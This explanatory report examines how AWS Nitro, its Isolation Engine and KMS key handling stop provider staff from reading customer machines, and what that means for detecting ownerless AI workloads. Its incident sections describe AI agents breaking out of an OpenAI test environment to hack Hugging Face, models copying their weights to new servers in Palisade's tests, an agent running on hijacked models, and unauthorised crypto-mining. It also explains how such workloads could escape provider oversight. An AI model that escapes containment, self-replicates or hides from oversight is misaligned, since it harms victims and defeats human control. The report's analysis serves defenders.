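# Cloud designs that deny providers access to customer machines, and what they mean for detecting ownerless AI workloads

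## What could cloud staff traditionally see, and what is an ownerless AI workload?

Cloud computing is the rental of computers over the internet. A provider, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft or Google, owns the data centres and the machines in them. A customer opens an account, picks a size of machine, runs whatever software it likes and pays for the time. For years the provider's administrators could see what that software was doing. Some newer platforms prevent this. AWS built its Nitro System with no function that lets staff read a customer's memory, and confidential virtual machines use the processor to shut out the provider's software as well. Banks, hospitals and governments have good reasons to want this protection, but it would also make it harder for a provider to tell whether a rented machine was running an AI system that nobody directs or answers for.

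### How a rented machine works

The physical server in the data centre is called the host. Customers seldom rent a whole host, so a program called the hypervisor divides it into virtual machines. To the software inside it, each virtual machine looks like a separate computer with its own processor, memory, disk and network card. (AWS calls a rented machine an instance.) Most of the time the hypervisor does nothing. For example, a virtual machine that needs to add two numbers sends the instruction straight to the real processor, according to AWS's *Traditional virtualization primer*. The hypervisor intercepts sensitive instructions, such as those that change the processor's control registers, because they could disturb the other machines on the host. It emulates a permitted result and then returns control to the virtual machine.

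A separate set of systems, the control plane, starts and stops virtual machines, chooses a host for each, connects disks and networks, and handles billing. None of these tasks requires reading a machine's memory.

Security engineers sort data by where it is. Data at rest sits on a disk, data in transit crosses a network, and data in use is in memory while a program works on it. Encryption protects disks and network traffic well but does much less for data in use, because a program ordinarily needs the plain values. Rocha and Correia's *Lucy in the Sky without Diamonds*, a 2011 workshop paper on theft by cloud insiders, gives the example of payroll software, which cannot process payrolls that are entirely encrypted. Fully homomorphic encryption allows calculation on data without decrypting it, but in 2011 it was too slow to solve this problem. The lack of protection for memory also weakens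 disk encryption, because when the customer's own operating system encrypts the disk, the key normally stays in memory while the machine runs.

### What an administrator of an older host could read

A hypervisor is a fairly small program that relies on other software to operate disks and network cards. In older clouds, that software was a general-purpose operating system, which ran in its own privileged virtual machine beside the customers' machines. In Xen, the hypervisor behind the early machines of AWS's rental service EC2, this privileged machine is called domain 0, or Dom0. The equivalent in Microsoft's Hyper-V is the root partition. Anyone who logged in to Dom0 as root, the account with full privileges on a Linux system, had the tools to manage every customer's machine on that host.

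Rocha and Correia showed what an attacker could do with those tools, working entirely remotely. They ran a single customer machine with a web server on a Xen host, and gave their imagined attacker root access to Dom0 but no password for the customer's machine. One command, dump-core, wrote the machine's entire memory to a file. A text search of the file found the login password and the password protecting the web server's key. The researchers searched for passwords they already knew, to prove they were there; a real thief would have had to pick them out from everything else. An off-the-shelf tool then found the server's private key, since such keys sit in memory in a recognisable format. The attacker could also take a snapshot of the customer's disk volume, open it in Dom0 and copy the files.

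The attacker in these demonstrations used ordinary management functions. Reading a virtual machine's memory from outside, through the hypervisor, is called memory introspection, and investigators can use it to look for malware just as a thief can use it to look for passwords. In *Memory Forensics Using VMI For Cloud Computing*, a 2016 conference talk, Zillner presented a service that put a standard forensic tool on the hosts of a Xen cloud so that investigators could examine customers' machines.

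*Reinventing virtualization with the AWS Nitro System*, a post on Amazon technology chief Werner Vogels's blog, All Things Distributed, says that the administrator of a typical off-the-shelf hypervisor has full access and can change any component. AWS eliminated Dom0 from its new designs starting with the C5 machines of 2017, according to AWS's *The Nitro System journey*.

### A promise, a record, or no means

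In 2011, providers guarded against insiders by keeping most staff away from the physical servers, enforcing a zero-tolerance policy for employees who looked at customer data, and logging access to the servers that held it. Rocha and Correia thought these measures were worthwhile but insufficient. Their attacks needed no physical access, and policy and logs take effect only after the theft, so they do little to deter an employee who has already resigned.

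Their objection depends on the difference between three kinds of limit. A provider may promise not to look at customer machines and discipline staff who break the promise. It may keep an access log, from which an auditor or the customer can learn afterwards that someone looked. Or it may be unable to look, because the host offers no login and no command that reads customer memory. A customer with secrets will prefer that the provider be unable to look, but this stops investigators as well as thieves. An investigator with a suspicious machine will prefer a promise, since it can include exceptions for abuse and court orders, and a log would only record the investigator's access.

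Limits on access can apply to individual employees, the provider's software, or the company as a whole. Employees are the easiest to restrict, because the provider can remove the login and the dump command that a rogue administrator would use. The hypervisor still manages the memory that holds the customer's data, so a faulty or malicious hypervisor could read that data even on a host where no human can log in. Confidential virtual machines address this by having the processor protect memory from the hypervisor. The company as a whole is the hardest to restrict, because it writes the software, signs the updates, buys the hardware and decides which host runs which customer's machine.

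Rocha and Correia's last attack shows why that final power matters. They imagined a cloud with locked-down hosts, on which the hypervisor had no memory-dump function. Such a host could prove its condition to the customer by attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about which software it had loaded. After the customer had checked and accepted the statement, the insider started the customer's machine on an unprotected host, where dump-core still worked. They did not believe a provider could disable moving machines between hosts, because it is so basic to running a cloud. The company may therefore still be able to read a customer's data even if no individual employee can and no locked-down host allows it.

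### What makes an AI workload ownerless

Most of the AI systems at issue here are agents. An agent is a language model connected to a program called a harness, which gives the model a goal, then repeatedly lets it run commands on a computer and shows it the results. The model is a large file of numbers called weights. Some developers publish this file, making the model "open-weight", and anyone with suitable hardware can then run it without asking permission or leaving a trace with the developer.

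An ownerless AI workload is an AI system running on rented computers with no person or organisation that gives it instructions or would accept responsibility for it if the provider called. Someone still owns the hardware, and the account still has a name on it.

A workload could become ownerless through escape, in which a model copies its weights, or has them copied, out of its developer's control and runs somewhere else. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technology, described a version of this in ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026). In his scenario, an AI system finds a cloud company to run on and either pays for the service itself or uses the account of people who don't know it is there. In the second case, the workload has no owner even though the account holders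 are renting the machine.

An AI workload can also become ownerless through abandonment, without any hacking. For example, a small firm starts an agent with a broad goal and a recurring payment, then dissolves or loses the only employee who knew about it. The agent keeps working until the money runs out.

Somebody might also release an agent on purpose, giving it funds and then giving up control. People have already placed agents in sealed hardware that they themselves cannot enter. But a deliberately released agent can still have an owner, such as a hidden criminal who launched it and collects the proceeds.

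For example, a shell company, one that exists on paper with no staff or business of its own, might rent a virtual machine with a single high-end graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs AI models. The disk is encrypted, an open-weight model runs on the machine inside an agent harness, and the shell company's account pays the bill on time. Renting such a machine is inexpensive. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) put the price at one to two dollars an hour, or about $9,000 to $17,500 a year.

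The shell company might front for a privacy-conscious start-up, a gang of fraudsters, or no one at all. On an old Xen host, an operator could have dumped the machine's memory and probably found the agent's instructions, recent text and passwords, though much of the model would have been in the GPU's separate memory. The operator could then have seen what the agent was doing. But whether any human was behind it depends on facts outside the machine, and the memory would have held only clues, such as the date of the last human instruction.

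### What has happened so far

The best-documented case of AI agents out of their developer's control is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents ran on OpenAI models, mainly an unreleased research model but also GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI was testing their hacking skills in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. According to OpenAI's August technical report, agents began exploiting flaws in an internal store of software packages on 8 July, which let them reach the internet. They reasoned that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their test tasks and found users' credentials exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran their own code on 41 of the company's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

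It took nine days from the start of the intrusion to trace the agents to their owner. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI got in touch the next day as a worried customer. On 19 July an alert about OpenAI's own systems prompted an investigation there, and on 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same third-party account that the agents had used for storage. OpenAI had missed earlier chances to find the problem. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* highlighted an alert on 27 June, after which on-call staff decided that the test could continue.

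So the attribution depended on the victim's and the owner's records, and on both companies being willing to compare them. An ownerless workload would leave only the victim's records. The incident also differed from an ownerless workload because OpenAI was running the models and could stop them. It did so over the following days, although on 29 July it found one last copy from the same model family still in use. The agents were also pursuing tasks that people had set. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told the Associated Press that the agents did what their training had taught them to do and that the containment was extremely lax.

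An agent took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing provider. It gained full control inside the customer's container (a walled-off space for one customer's software) and attacked Hugging Face from there. Modal confirmed that its platform and the isolation between customers had held.

To escape, a model must also copy itself, and Air and colleagues at the safety group Palisade Research tested this ability in May 2026. They told models to break into a server with a known weakness, steal the login details, copy a model and its harness across, and start the copy. The open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 16 of 48 attempts, not counting refusals. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 36, compared with 2 of 36 for Opus 4, which is nine months older. Claude's weights stay on its developer's servers, so in those runs it copied Qwen's. In another trial, the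 researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on a rented machine in Canada. It copied itself to the United States, each copy attacked the next target, and within 2 hours and 41 minutes there were also working copies in Finland and India.

Outside experts were cautious about what this meant. Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence told Live Science, in *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, that the agent had performed a series of fairly standard intrusion tasks. The security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly, whose remarks to The Guardian appear in Landymore's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compared the test servers to soft jelly and said that sending 100 gigabytes across a company network for each new copy would be very noticeable. Air and colleagues conceded much of this. Each target had a single easy flaw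 and no defences, the prompt named the target, and finding vulnerable GPU servers on the open internet is probably the main obstacle. Such transfers would stand out on an office network but less so in a GPU cloud, where, as Air and colleagues noted, large model transfers are routine. A bigger difference between this test and a self-sustaining workload is that Palisade supplied the machines and the goal, ended the trial when it had seen enough, and did not require any copy to pay for anything or avoid notice.

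The capability has since spread. In October, the Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) reported in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and stronger ones can replicate end to end in simplified tests, and that models small enough for cheap devices may follow within months. They were concerned about Android TV boxes and smart ovens. A replicator on those devices would be outside any cloud provider's reach, even if the provider could read everything on its own machines.

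Criminals have come closest to an ownerless AI workload. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) describes an agent built to take up to 100,000 actions without human approval while running on AI models hijacked from other people, who would pay for their use. The security firm Symantec captured its instructions with a decoy server that did not run the agent's tools, so how well it works is unclear. The agent still has owners, who set its goals. As for how an agent might get money, Live Science mentions an experimental one, built by scientists linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, that mined cryptocurrency without permission.

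As of October 2026, nobody had documented a self-sustaining ownerless workload. That month, *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) listed breaking into systems and breaking out of containment as things AI agents had already done, but classed full escape as hypothetical. Such a workload could go unnoticed, however. Hugging Face investigated because someone had broken in, whereas an agent on the shell company's machine that paid its bills and attacked nobody would give no one a reason to investigate.

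## How does the AWS Nitro System remove operator access?

AWS designed the Nitro System without the Dom0 login and the memory-dump command that exposed customers on old Xen hosts. According to AWS, no system or person, including staff with the highest privileges, can log in to a Nitro host, read the memory of a customer's machine, or read customer data on encrypted disks. Every type of EC2 machine introduced since the start of 2018 runs on Nitro, according to a white paper on its security design (AWS, 2024). If the shell company rented a current GPU machine from AWS, a suspicious operator could not read the agent's instructions from memory.

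### What replaced Dom0

AWS moved Dom0's work off the host's main processors in stages, starting with networking in 2013, then network storage in 2014 and everything else by 2017, according to All Things Distributed.

Most of the work now happens on Nitro Cards. Each card is a small computer with its own AWS-designed chip and firmware (built-in software). The cards share a case and a power supply with the host's main board, but customers' software runs only on the main board, according to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*. The cards and the main board communicate over PCIe, the fast internal connection that servers also use for graphics cards and solid-state drives. Some cards handle customers' private networks or the disks inside the host. Others connect to Elastic Block Store (EBS), AWS's service for renting disks over the network. A card looks like an ordinary disk or network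 adapter to the customer's operating system. Data passes between the customer's machine and the card without going through the hypervisor.

The main card, the Nitro Controller, took over Dom0's management role. It is the only gateway between the host and AWS's control plane, so every command to start or stop a customer's machine goes through it.

That left little for the Nitro Hypervisor to do. It divides the processors and memory among customers' machines, assigns devices to them, and starts and stops them when the Controller sends the command. AWS left out networking software, general-purpose file systems and, above all, a shell, the program that lets a person type commands to a computer. Even someone who used a bug to run their own code inside the hypervisor would have few tools and no network connection.

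The Nitro Security Chip sits on the main board and protects the server's firmware. On most servers, the hypervisor stops customers' software from rewriting the firmware. AWS also rents out bare-metal machines, which are whole servers with no hypervisor, so it needed separate hardware to stop one customer from leaving altered firmware behind for the next.

### Checking the software before a host starts

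Removing the login would achieve little if someone could start the host with different software. AWS guards against this with secure boot, in which each piece of software checks the next one before starting it.

When a host powers up, the Security Chip holds the main processors in reset so they cannot run anything. The Controller starts first, using code that the manufacturer built permanently into its chip. Each stage takes a cryptographic fingerprint of the next. A separate security device, the trusted platform module, protects the keys that unlock the rest of the software. If a fingerprint has changed, the rest of the software stays encrypted and the host immediately goes out of service. If the fingerprints match, the Controller checks the firmware on the main board, and the Security Chip then lets the main processors run. The Controller loads the hypervisor from its own encrypted drive.

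AWS signs the software that secure boot accepts. Secure boot therefore stops an intruder, or an employee acting alone who cannot sign software, but it does not limit what AWS itself can sign. AWS can also replace the hypervisor while customers' machines keep running, with almost no noticeable effect on them. Customers take no part in the secure boot checks, although they can obtain attestation about the software inside their own machines.

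### Attaching a disk to a running machine

AWS's *Putting the pieces together* follows one request through the whole system. A customer wants to attach an encrypted EBS volume (a virtual disk stored elsewhere in the data centre) to a running machine.

1. The customer sends the command AttachVolume. The control plane checks the customer's identity and permissions, then splits the job among several small services. Each service can send the Controller only the commands it needs for its own part.
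2. The EC2 control plane reserves a disk device on the host's storage card. The EBS control plane supplies the network details of the servers that hold the volume, along with an encrypted copy of the volume's data key, which locks and unlocks its contents.
3. AWS's Key Management Service (KMS) decrypts the data key, provided that the customer has permission to use the master key protecting it. KMS then encrypts the data key again so that only the Nitro Card on that particular host can open it, and sends it to the Controller over an encrypted connection.
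4. The storage card decrypts the data key. It keeps the key in its own temporary memory for as long as the volume is attached.
5. The Controller instructs the hypervisor to assign the reserved device to the customer's machine. The hypervisor does so and signals to the machine that a new disk is available.
6. The customer's operating system uses the disk normally. The card encrypts every block of data before it leaves the host, and decrypts the blocks that come back.

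The EC2 and EBS control planes arrange the connection but handle the data key only in encrypted form. The hypervisor connects the disk without receiving the key or the data, and the EBS servers store encrypted blocks. On the host, readable data exists only in the customer's machine and, briefly, on the card that encrypts it. An operator would need access to one of those two places to read the data, and AWS provides no login or command for doing so. Customers can also keep readable data off the card by encrypting it inside the operating system first.

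The EBS control plane also specifies to KMS which host should be able to open the data key, so the protection depends on the control plane naming a genuine Nitro host. In Rocha and Correia's last attack, an insider secretly started a customer's machine on an unprotected host. To read an encrypted volume that way on AWS, the insider would also have to get KMS to prepare the key for the wrong host. AWS makes this harder by dividing the work among services with separate permissions, and by requiring that the customer has recently authorised use of the key.

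### Commands in, answers out

Nitro components respond to commands and never initiate communication, according to AWS's *Passive communications design*. The hypervisor accepts commands from the Controller over a private channel, and the Controller accepts commands from the control plane over the network. Each carries out the command and returns a result. The control plane also regularly collects usage measurements and command logs from the Controller, which never sends them unprompted.

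This makes intrusions easier to notice. An ordinary server makes outgoing connections all the time, so a malicious connection can blend in. On a Nitro host, any attempt by the hypervisor or the Controller to start a connection indicates a bug or a break-in, and AWS designed the system to raise an alarm. AWS had in mind attackers who escape from a customer's machine, but the design would also hinder someone who planted code in the hypervisor to send out copies of customers' memory.

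Staff who maintain a host must use the same route, through a limited set of administrative APIs, which are predefined commands that one program can send to another. The Controller cryptographically checks each sender's identity and permissions, and logs every command. According to AWS, none of the commands gives an operator access to customer data. AWS has also proved that the code that interprets incoming messages contains no memory errors, a common kind of flaw that lets attackers make a program do things it wasn't designed to do.

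Some cloud features need to copy a customer's memory off the machine, such as hibernation, which saves memory to disk so that the machine can later resume where it stopped. AWS's blog post *Confidential computing* explains that dedicated software handles these copies and encrypts them end to end, so that operators cannot read them.

Despite these restrictions, AWS could still use its control plane to stop the shell company's machine or disconnect it from the network without reading its memory.

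AWS backs the technical limits with a contract. AWS vice president Matt Wilson (2026), in *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, listed four layers of enforcement: separate hardware, software with no interactive access, logged administrative commands, and AWS's Service Terms. He also pointed to a 2023 review of the design by the security firm NCC Group. The contract matters most to customers if AWS changes the technology, since a new version that let staff in could break AWS's own terms.

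### What AWS gave up

Some rare faults appear only under a particular customer's workload. On a traditional host, an engineer could log in and examine the fault as it happened, but AWS engineers cannot do this on Nitro. Instead, at the customer's request, they work with the customer to reproduce the fault on debugging hardware that AWS keeps out of normal service.

AWS concedes that removing operator access can be less convenient, but considers it the better tradeoff for customers. AWS also has to test its software more thoroughly before release, because it cannot log in to investigate problems afterwards.

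This workaround would be of little use against an ownerless AI workload because it depends on a customer who notices a problem, asks for help and supplies enough information to recreate it. The shell company might have nobody to answer a request for that information, and a criminal behind it would have good reason to refuse. The debugging hardware suggests that AWS can build Nitro machines that its engineers can examine. The limit on access applies to the hosts that AWS uses for customers' ordinary work.

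### The Nitro Isolation Engine

On most Nitro hosts, a serious hypervisor bug could still expose one customer's data to another customer or to AWS's own software. In December 2025, AWS announced the Nitro Isolation Engine, a component meant to reduce this risk. It runs on Graviton5, the latest processor designed by AWS. The first Graviton5 machines were generally available by 10 June 2026, according to a later update to Amazon (2025).

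The Nitro Isolation Engine controls which memory each customer's machine can reach. A customer's operating system uses memory addresses as though it had a computer to itself. The processor converts those addresses into real locations using stage-two translation tables, and a machine cannot reach any location that its tables leave out. Whoever controls these tables controls the boundaries between customers. Dominic Mulligan (2025), in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, announced on behalf of the AWS proof team that the engine sits beneath the hypervisor and manages the tables itself.

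The hypervisor still controls which machines to create, how much memory each one gets and when each one runs. But it can no longer access a customer's memory directly, according to Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation*. It must send a request, known as a hypercall, to the isolation engine, which checks the request before acting on it. The engine also controls access to the contents of processor registers and to input and output devices. It erases memory before that memory passes from one customer's machine to another.

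AWS's earlier blog post on confidential computing described customers' machines as isolated from the hypervisor. That isolation was apparently weaker then, because, according to Amazon Science, the hypervisor had privileged access until AWS introduced the engine.

The design follows an idea that the computer scientist John Rushby named the "separation kernel" in 1981, in which a very small program enforces boundaries and leaves all other decisions to larger programs. The program had to be small because AWS wanted to prove its code correct, and the full hypervisor was too complicated for that. Amazon Science lists device drivers, the programs that operate particular pieces of hardware, among the hypervisor's complications. This does not quite fit the 2024 white paper, which says the hypervisor has no support for drivers of peripheral devices.

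### What the proofs establish

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to cover every case that a model of the program allows, while testing covers only the cases someone tried. AWS's team wrote its proofs in Isabelle/HOL, software that checks each logical step. The models and proofs came to about 260,000 lines in December 2025 and about 330,000 by June 2026. Amazon Science compares their scale with that of seL4, the first project to show that it was possible to verify a realistic operating-system kernel.

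Ali Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, set out four properties that the AWS team had proved:

- Memory safety: the engine never reads or writes beyond the memory that an operation should use.
- Absence of runtime errors: the engine never stops because it has met a value it cannot handle.
- Functional correctness: every verified hypercall does what its specification requires.
- Confidentiality and integrity: nobody without authorisation can read or change a customer's private data.

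The team proved the first three together. For each operation, it wrote a contract stating what must be true beforehand and what will be true afterwards. For example, if a virtual processor that is already running sends the engine a request to turn it on, the contract requires the engine to return an "already on" error and change nothing else. The proof works backwards from the required result to find the least that must be true at the start, then shows that the contract guarantees it. It also shows that every operation eventually finishes. Mulligan reported that the team used two other proof tools to check the locks that stop several processors from changing the same data at once.

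Confidentiality needed a different method, known as noninterference. It compares two hosts that are identical except that a customer's machine holds the password "apple" on one and "lemon" on the other. At first, an observer outside the customer's machine cannot tell the hosts apart. The engine then performs the same operation on both. If the observer still cannot tell them apart, the operation has revealed nothing about the password, but the observer could use any visible difference to work out which host holds which password. The team proved that the operations it covered create no such differences, apart from information that the design deliberately allows out. Some exceptions are unavoidable because, for example, a machine must be able to request a shutdown from the hypervisor.

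The proofs do not yet cover the whole engine. Saidi said they cover the hypercalls for starting, running and shutting down a virtual machine. Chong, Dockins and colleagues gave more detail in the abstract of a 2026 conference talk. They said the proofs covered the main hypercalls for managing virtual machines, power management, various utility functions, and part of the code that responds when a machine makes an invalid memory access. The proofs did not yet cover the management of PCI devices or the virtual interrupt controller, which passes signals from devices to a customer's machine. Mulligan's earlier announcement made the broader claim of correctness "for all operations", so the later list is the better guide to what AWS has proved.

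The missing device code matters for privacy because disks, network cards and GPUs can often read and write memory without going through the main processor. A mistake in the code that connects a device could therefore let that device reach the wrong customer's memory. AWS tests this code, but tests cannot rule out every such mistake.

The proofs also assume that the compiler correctly turns the engine's Rust source code into processor instructions, and that the hardware works as specified. AWS's *Isabelle/HOL* explains that the team built its proofs on a formal specification of the Graviton5 processor. If the real chip behaved differently, for instance because of a manufacturing defect or a timing leak that the specification omitted, the proofs might not apply. In June 2026 Saidi wrote that AWS planned to extend the proofs to all the engine's major security components, and to let outsiders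 inspect the source code and the proofs.

The proofs strengthen AWS's claim that its staff cannot access customer machines, as well as its claim that customers are isolated from each other. An operator's commands reach the host through the Controller and the hypervisor, and on Graviton5 the hypervisor has no direct access to customer memory that an operator could exploit. But the proofs apply only to the version of the engine that the team verified, so they would give no protection if AWS signed and loaded a different one.

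### Machines with different protection

The Isolation Engine is always on for Graviton5 machines and is unavailable on other processors. Nitro machines with Intel, AMD or earlier Graviton processors still have no operator login and no command for reading memory, but they depend on the unverified hypervisor to isolate customers' machines from each other.

Some also lack memory encryption, which protects against someone with physical access reading data from the memory hardware. AWS says encryption is always on from Graviton2, AMD Milan and Intel Ice Lake processors onwards, so older Nitro machines may not have it. On most of these machines, memory encryption would not stop a faulty hypervisor, because the processor decrypts data whenever software reads it in the normal way.

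AWS's oldest machines do not use Nitro. *Migrate to Nitro-based Amazon EC2 Dedicated Hosts* lists several families that still run on Xen on servers reserved for a single customer, including M4, C4, R4 and the GPU families G3 and P3, and recommends moving to Nitro. The P3dn variant of P3 already runs on Nitro. AWS's claim that staff have no means of access does not cover Xen hosts, where customers must rely more on internal rules and access logs.

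Customers cannot tell from the name of an old machine type which protection it has. AWS (2022) announced in November that it could run previous generations of machines on Nitro hardware, so that customers could keep using them after the original servers wore out. Customers cannot see which hardware a particular machine is using, according to an answer in AWS re:Post's *Nitro support for Legacy EC2 instances*. A customer who needs the no-operator-access design would do better to choose a newer type.

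Bare-metal machines have no AWS hypervisor on the main processors, so the Isolation Engine and its proofs do not apply to them. They are not necessarily less private, because the customer has the whole main board and AWS has no hypervisor through which to try to inspect memory. The Controller can still start, stop or reset the server through the Security Chip and a private management connection. Disks work much as they do on virtual machines, except that the storage card notifies the customer's operating system directly when it attaches a new one.

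### GPUs and AI chips

AWS also claims that no operator can access data that a customer sends to a GPU or machine-learning accelerator attached to a Nitro machine. These chips perform most of an AI model's computation. AWS names its own AI chips, Inferentia and Trainium, and the GPU machine types P4, P5, G5 and G6.

The hypervisor connects the customer's machine directly to the GPU, and data then moves between them without passing through AWS's management software. AWSInsider (2024) reported that AWS's first goal for AI hardware was to completely isolate customers' AI data from the company running the infrastructure. AWS also planned encrypted connections for Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs and its own second-generation Trainium chips.

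The Isolation Engine's proofs do not yet support the claim about GPUs. The first Graviton5 machines, M9g and M9gd, are general-purpose and have no GPUs, and the code for managing PCI devices, which would include GPUs, is still on the team's to-do list. The lack of any access command, along with AWS's contract and internal controls, protects the shell company's GPU machine.

An agent's harness can run on an ordinary processor and send requests to a model elsewhere, so the agent does not need its own GPU. Amazon markets Graviton5 for AI agents, and reports that Meta has signed up to use tens of millions of Graviton cores for them. An ownerless agent could use the same machines, where even AWS's hypervisor has no direct access to its memory. Its requests to the model would still cross a network.

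## Who can decrypt a customer's disks and stored files?

AWS's claim that nobody can read a customer's disks covers only encrypted disks, and customers can still create EBS volumes without encryption. Who can read encrypted data depends on who can obtain the key or get AWS's key service to use it for them.

### One key for the disk, another for the key

AWS protects disks with envelope encryption. A data key encrypts the disk's contents, and a master key in KMS encrypts the data key. EBS can safely store the encrypted data key beside the encrypted data. KMS decrypts only the short data key and never handles the disk's contents, so the master key never has to leave KMS.

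AWS's *How Amazon EBS encryption works* sets out what happens over the life of a disk. Different people and programs can trigger each step:

1. The customer creates an encrypted volume and chooses a master key. EC2 asks KMS for a data key, and KMS normally returns it in encrypted form only. (If the new volume is a copy of unencrypted data, EC2 also has KMS decrypt the data key at once, so that it can encrypt the contents.)
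2. The customer attaches the volume to a machine. The request lets EC2 obtain a grant, which is a limited permission to use the master key, and KMS decrypts the data key for the Nitro Card on that host. EBS must supply the volume's ID each time, because KMS ties the encrypted data key to it.
3. While the volume is attached, the card encrypts and decrypts data without contacting KMS again. Any program in the customer's machine with permission to read a file can trigger decryption, and so can an intruder who has taken over the machine.
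4. The customer detaches the volume, and the card discards the data key. Anyone who wants to read the disk again needs a new grant.

None of these steps involves an AWS operator. AWS's guide to KMS says that the decrypted data key is held in the hypervisor's memory, but the Nitro documents say it is held on the card. The guide probably describes older hosts, where the key would have been easier for an administrator to reach.

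### What AWS claims about its key service

KMS keeps its master keys in hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant computers built to hold keys. A module decrypts a master key only in its own temporary memory, for the few milliseconds an operation takes. AWS says it has no mechanism for anyone, including its own staff, to view or export a readable master key.

In a December 2025 talk, which Kazuya transcribed in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, KMS product manager Kevin Lee said that a module serving customers has no remote login, private interface or debugging tool. Staff can load new software only after a restart has wiped the module's memory, including its keys, and several people must approve the change. AWS submits each version of the software for evaluation under FIPS 140-3, a US government standard. Lee said the software is always either validated or being validated, so a new version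 may apparently run before its evaluation is finished.

These controls prevent someone from stealing a master key, but an attacker doesn't need to steal the key if KMS will decrypt data with it on request. A customer's privacy therefore also depends on which requests KMS accepts. KMS handles more than 30 billion requests an hour.

### Tying each use of a key to the customer

Many requests to KMS come from other AWS services. For example, when a customer downloads an encrypted file from Amazon S3, AWS's file storage service, S3 has to request the data key from KMS. If AWS had given S3 standing permission to use every customer's master key, an S3 engineer or an intruder in S3 might have been able to decrypt anybody's files.

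AWS uses Forward Access Sessions instead. A service that acts for a customer passes on that customer's identity and permissions along with its own. In the example from AWS's *Forward access sessions* (2025), a program that has taken on the role "data-reader" (a set of permissions) asks S3 for a file. S3 checks that data-reader may read the file. It then sends KMS a request on data-reader's behalf, and KMS checks that data-reader may also use the master key. If either check fails, the download fails.

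AWS says that this makes sensitive permissions depend cryptographically on the customer's authorisation, and that no super-user key gives one service access to a customer's resources in another. CloudTrail, AWS's activity log for customers, records the requests. For disks, these sessions and the grants together enforce AWS's rule that the customer must have recently authorised use of the key.

In this system "the customer" means anyone or anything with valid credentials for the account. Samuel Waymouth, an AWS security specialist who spoke alongside Lee, showed a key policy that allowed only a program on an EC2 machine to use the key. Waymouth also warned that malicious code running on a customer's machine could use such permissions to decrypt data. An AI agent could do the same for as long as the account stayed open, if the shell company had given its machine a suitable role. Its requests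 to KMS would be properly authorised whether or not any human was still involved.

### Four arrangements for holding the key

The table compares the options for data that an AWS service stores. The last column shows what AWS could do as a company if it chose to or if a court ordered it to.

| Arrangement | Individual staff | Automated service | AWS as a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| No encryption | Limited by internal rules and logs | Handles readable data | Could read the data |
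| AWS-managed key | No means of access to the key, according to AWS | Decrypts for authorised users of the account | Disputed |
| Customer-managed key | No means of access to the key, according to AWS | Decrypts if the customer's key policy allows it | Disputed |
| Key held outside AWS | No access to the external key | Decrypts while the customer's own system responds | Needs the external key, unless it has kept readable data or a data key |

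Disks mostly remain unencrypted because customers overlook them. Customers can make encryption automatic for new volumes, but AWS's *Enable Amazon EBS encryption by default* (2025) explains that they must do so separately in each region and that the setting doesn't affect existing volumes. A customer cannot encrypt an existing volume in place and has to copy the data to a new one. Until then, EBS stores the data in a form that its own software can read. AWS limits which staff can reach such systems and logs what they do, but Rocha and Correia found such promises and records insufficient in 2011.

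If a customer turns on encryption without choosing a key, EBS uses a master key that AWS manages in the customer's account. The AWS service sets that key's policy, which lists who may use the key and for what. With a customer-managed key, the customer writes the policy and can disable the key. Both kinds of key are normally kept in the same AWS-run security modules.

For that reason, Rogers (2025) treats the two kinds of key as equally exposed to a US court in *Key players*, an analysis for the data-centre advisory body Uptime Institute. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, requires providers to hand over data in their possession, custody or control, even when they store it abroad. Rogers argues that a provider running the key service controls the keys, and that a court could compel it to decrypt.

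AWS disagrees. Its *Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act* describes customer-managed keys as "inaccessible to AWS" and says that the company can answer legal demands only where it has the technical ability. It adds that the act created no new power to make providers decrypt communications. AWS also reports that, since it began counting in 2020, it has not disclosed to the US government any business or government customer's content stored outside the United States. That statistic excludes data stored in the United States, so it would not cover the shell company's data if the company rented a machine in Virginia. AWS acknowledges that it discloses customer content in response to a limited number of requests.

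AWS and Rogers mean different things by access. AWS is describing a system from which nobody can remove a master key, while Rogers is concerned with who runs that system. AWS's services routinely use customers' keys to decrypt data, and only authorisation checks, which AWS also runs, prevent them from doing so for somebody else. As designed, the checks would stop an employee acting alone, but they are weaker evidence about what the company could do if it were willing to change its own systems.

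### Keys held outside the provider

A customer who doesn't accept this can keep the master key on equipment outside AWS. AWS's *External key stores* describes how KMS encrypts each data key with its own key material, then sends it to the customer's system for a second layer of encryption. Neither party can remove both layers alone. Every later decryption of a data key requires the customer's system, so the customer can stop AWS from decrypting data keys by switching that system off. Google offers a similar service, and its Key Access Justifications feature can attach a reason to each request.

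AWS discourages most customers from keeping their keys in an external system. In Lee's talk, the advice on when to use this option was "ideally never", and one AWS product manager compared it to running "your own tunnel to oxygen". If the external system fails or responds slowly, the customer may be unable to start machines or open files, and losing the external key makes the data unrecoverable.

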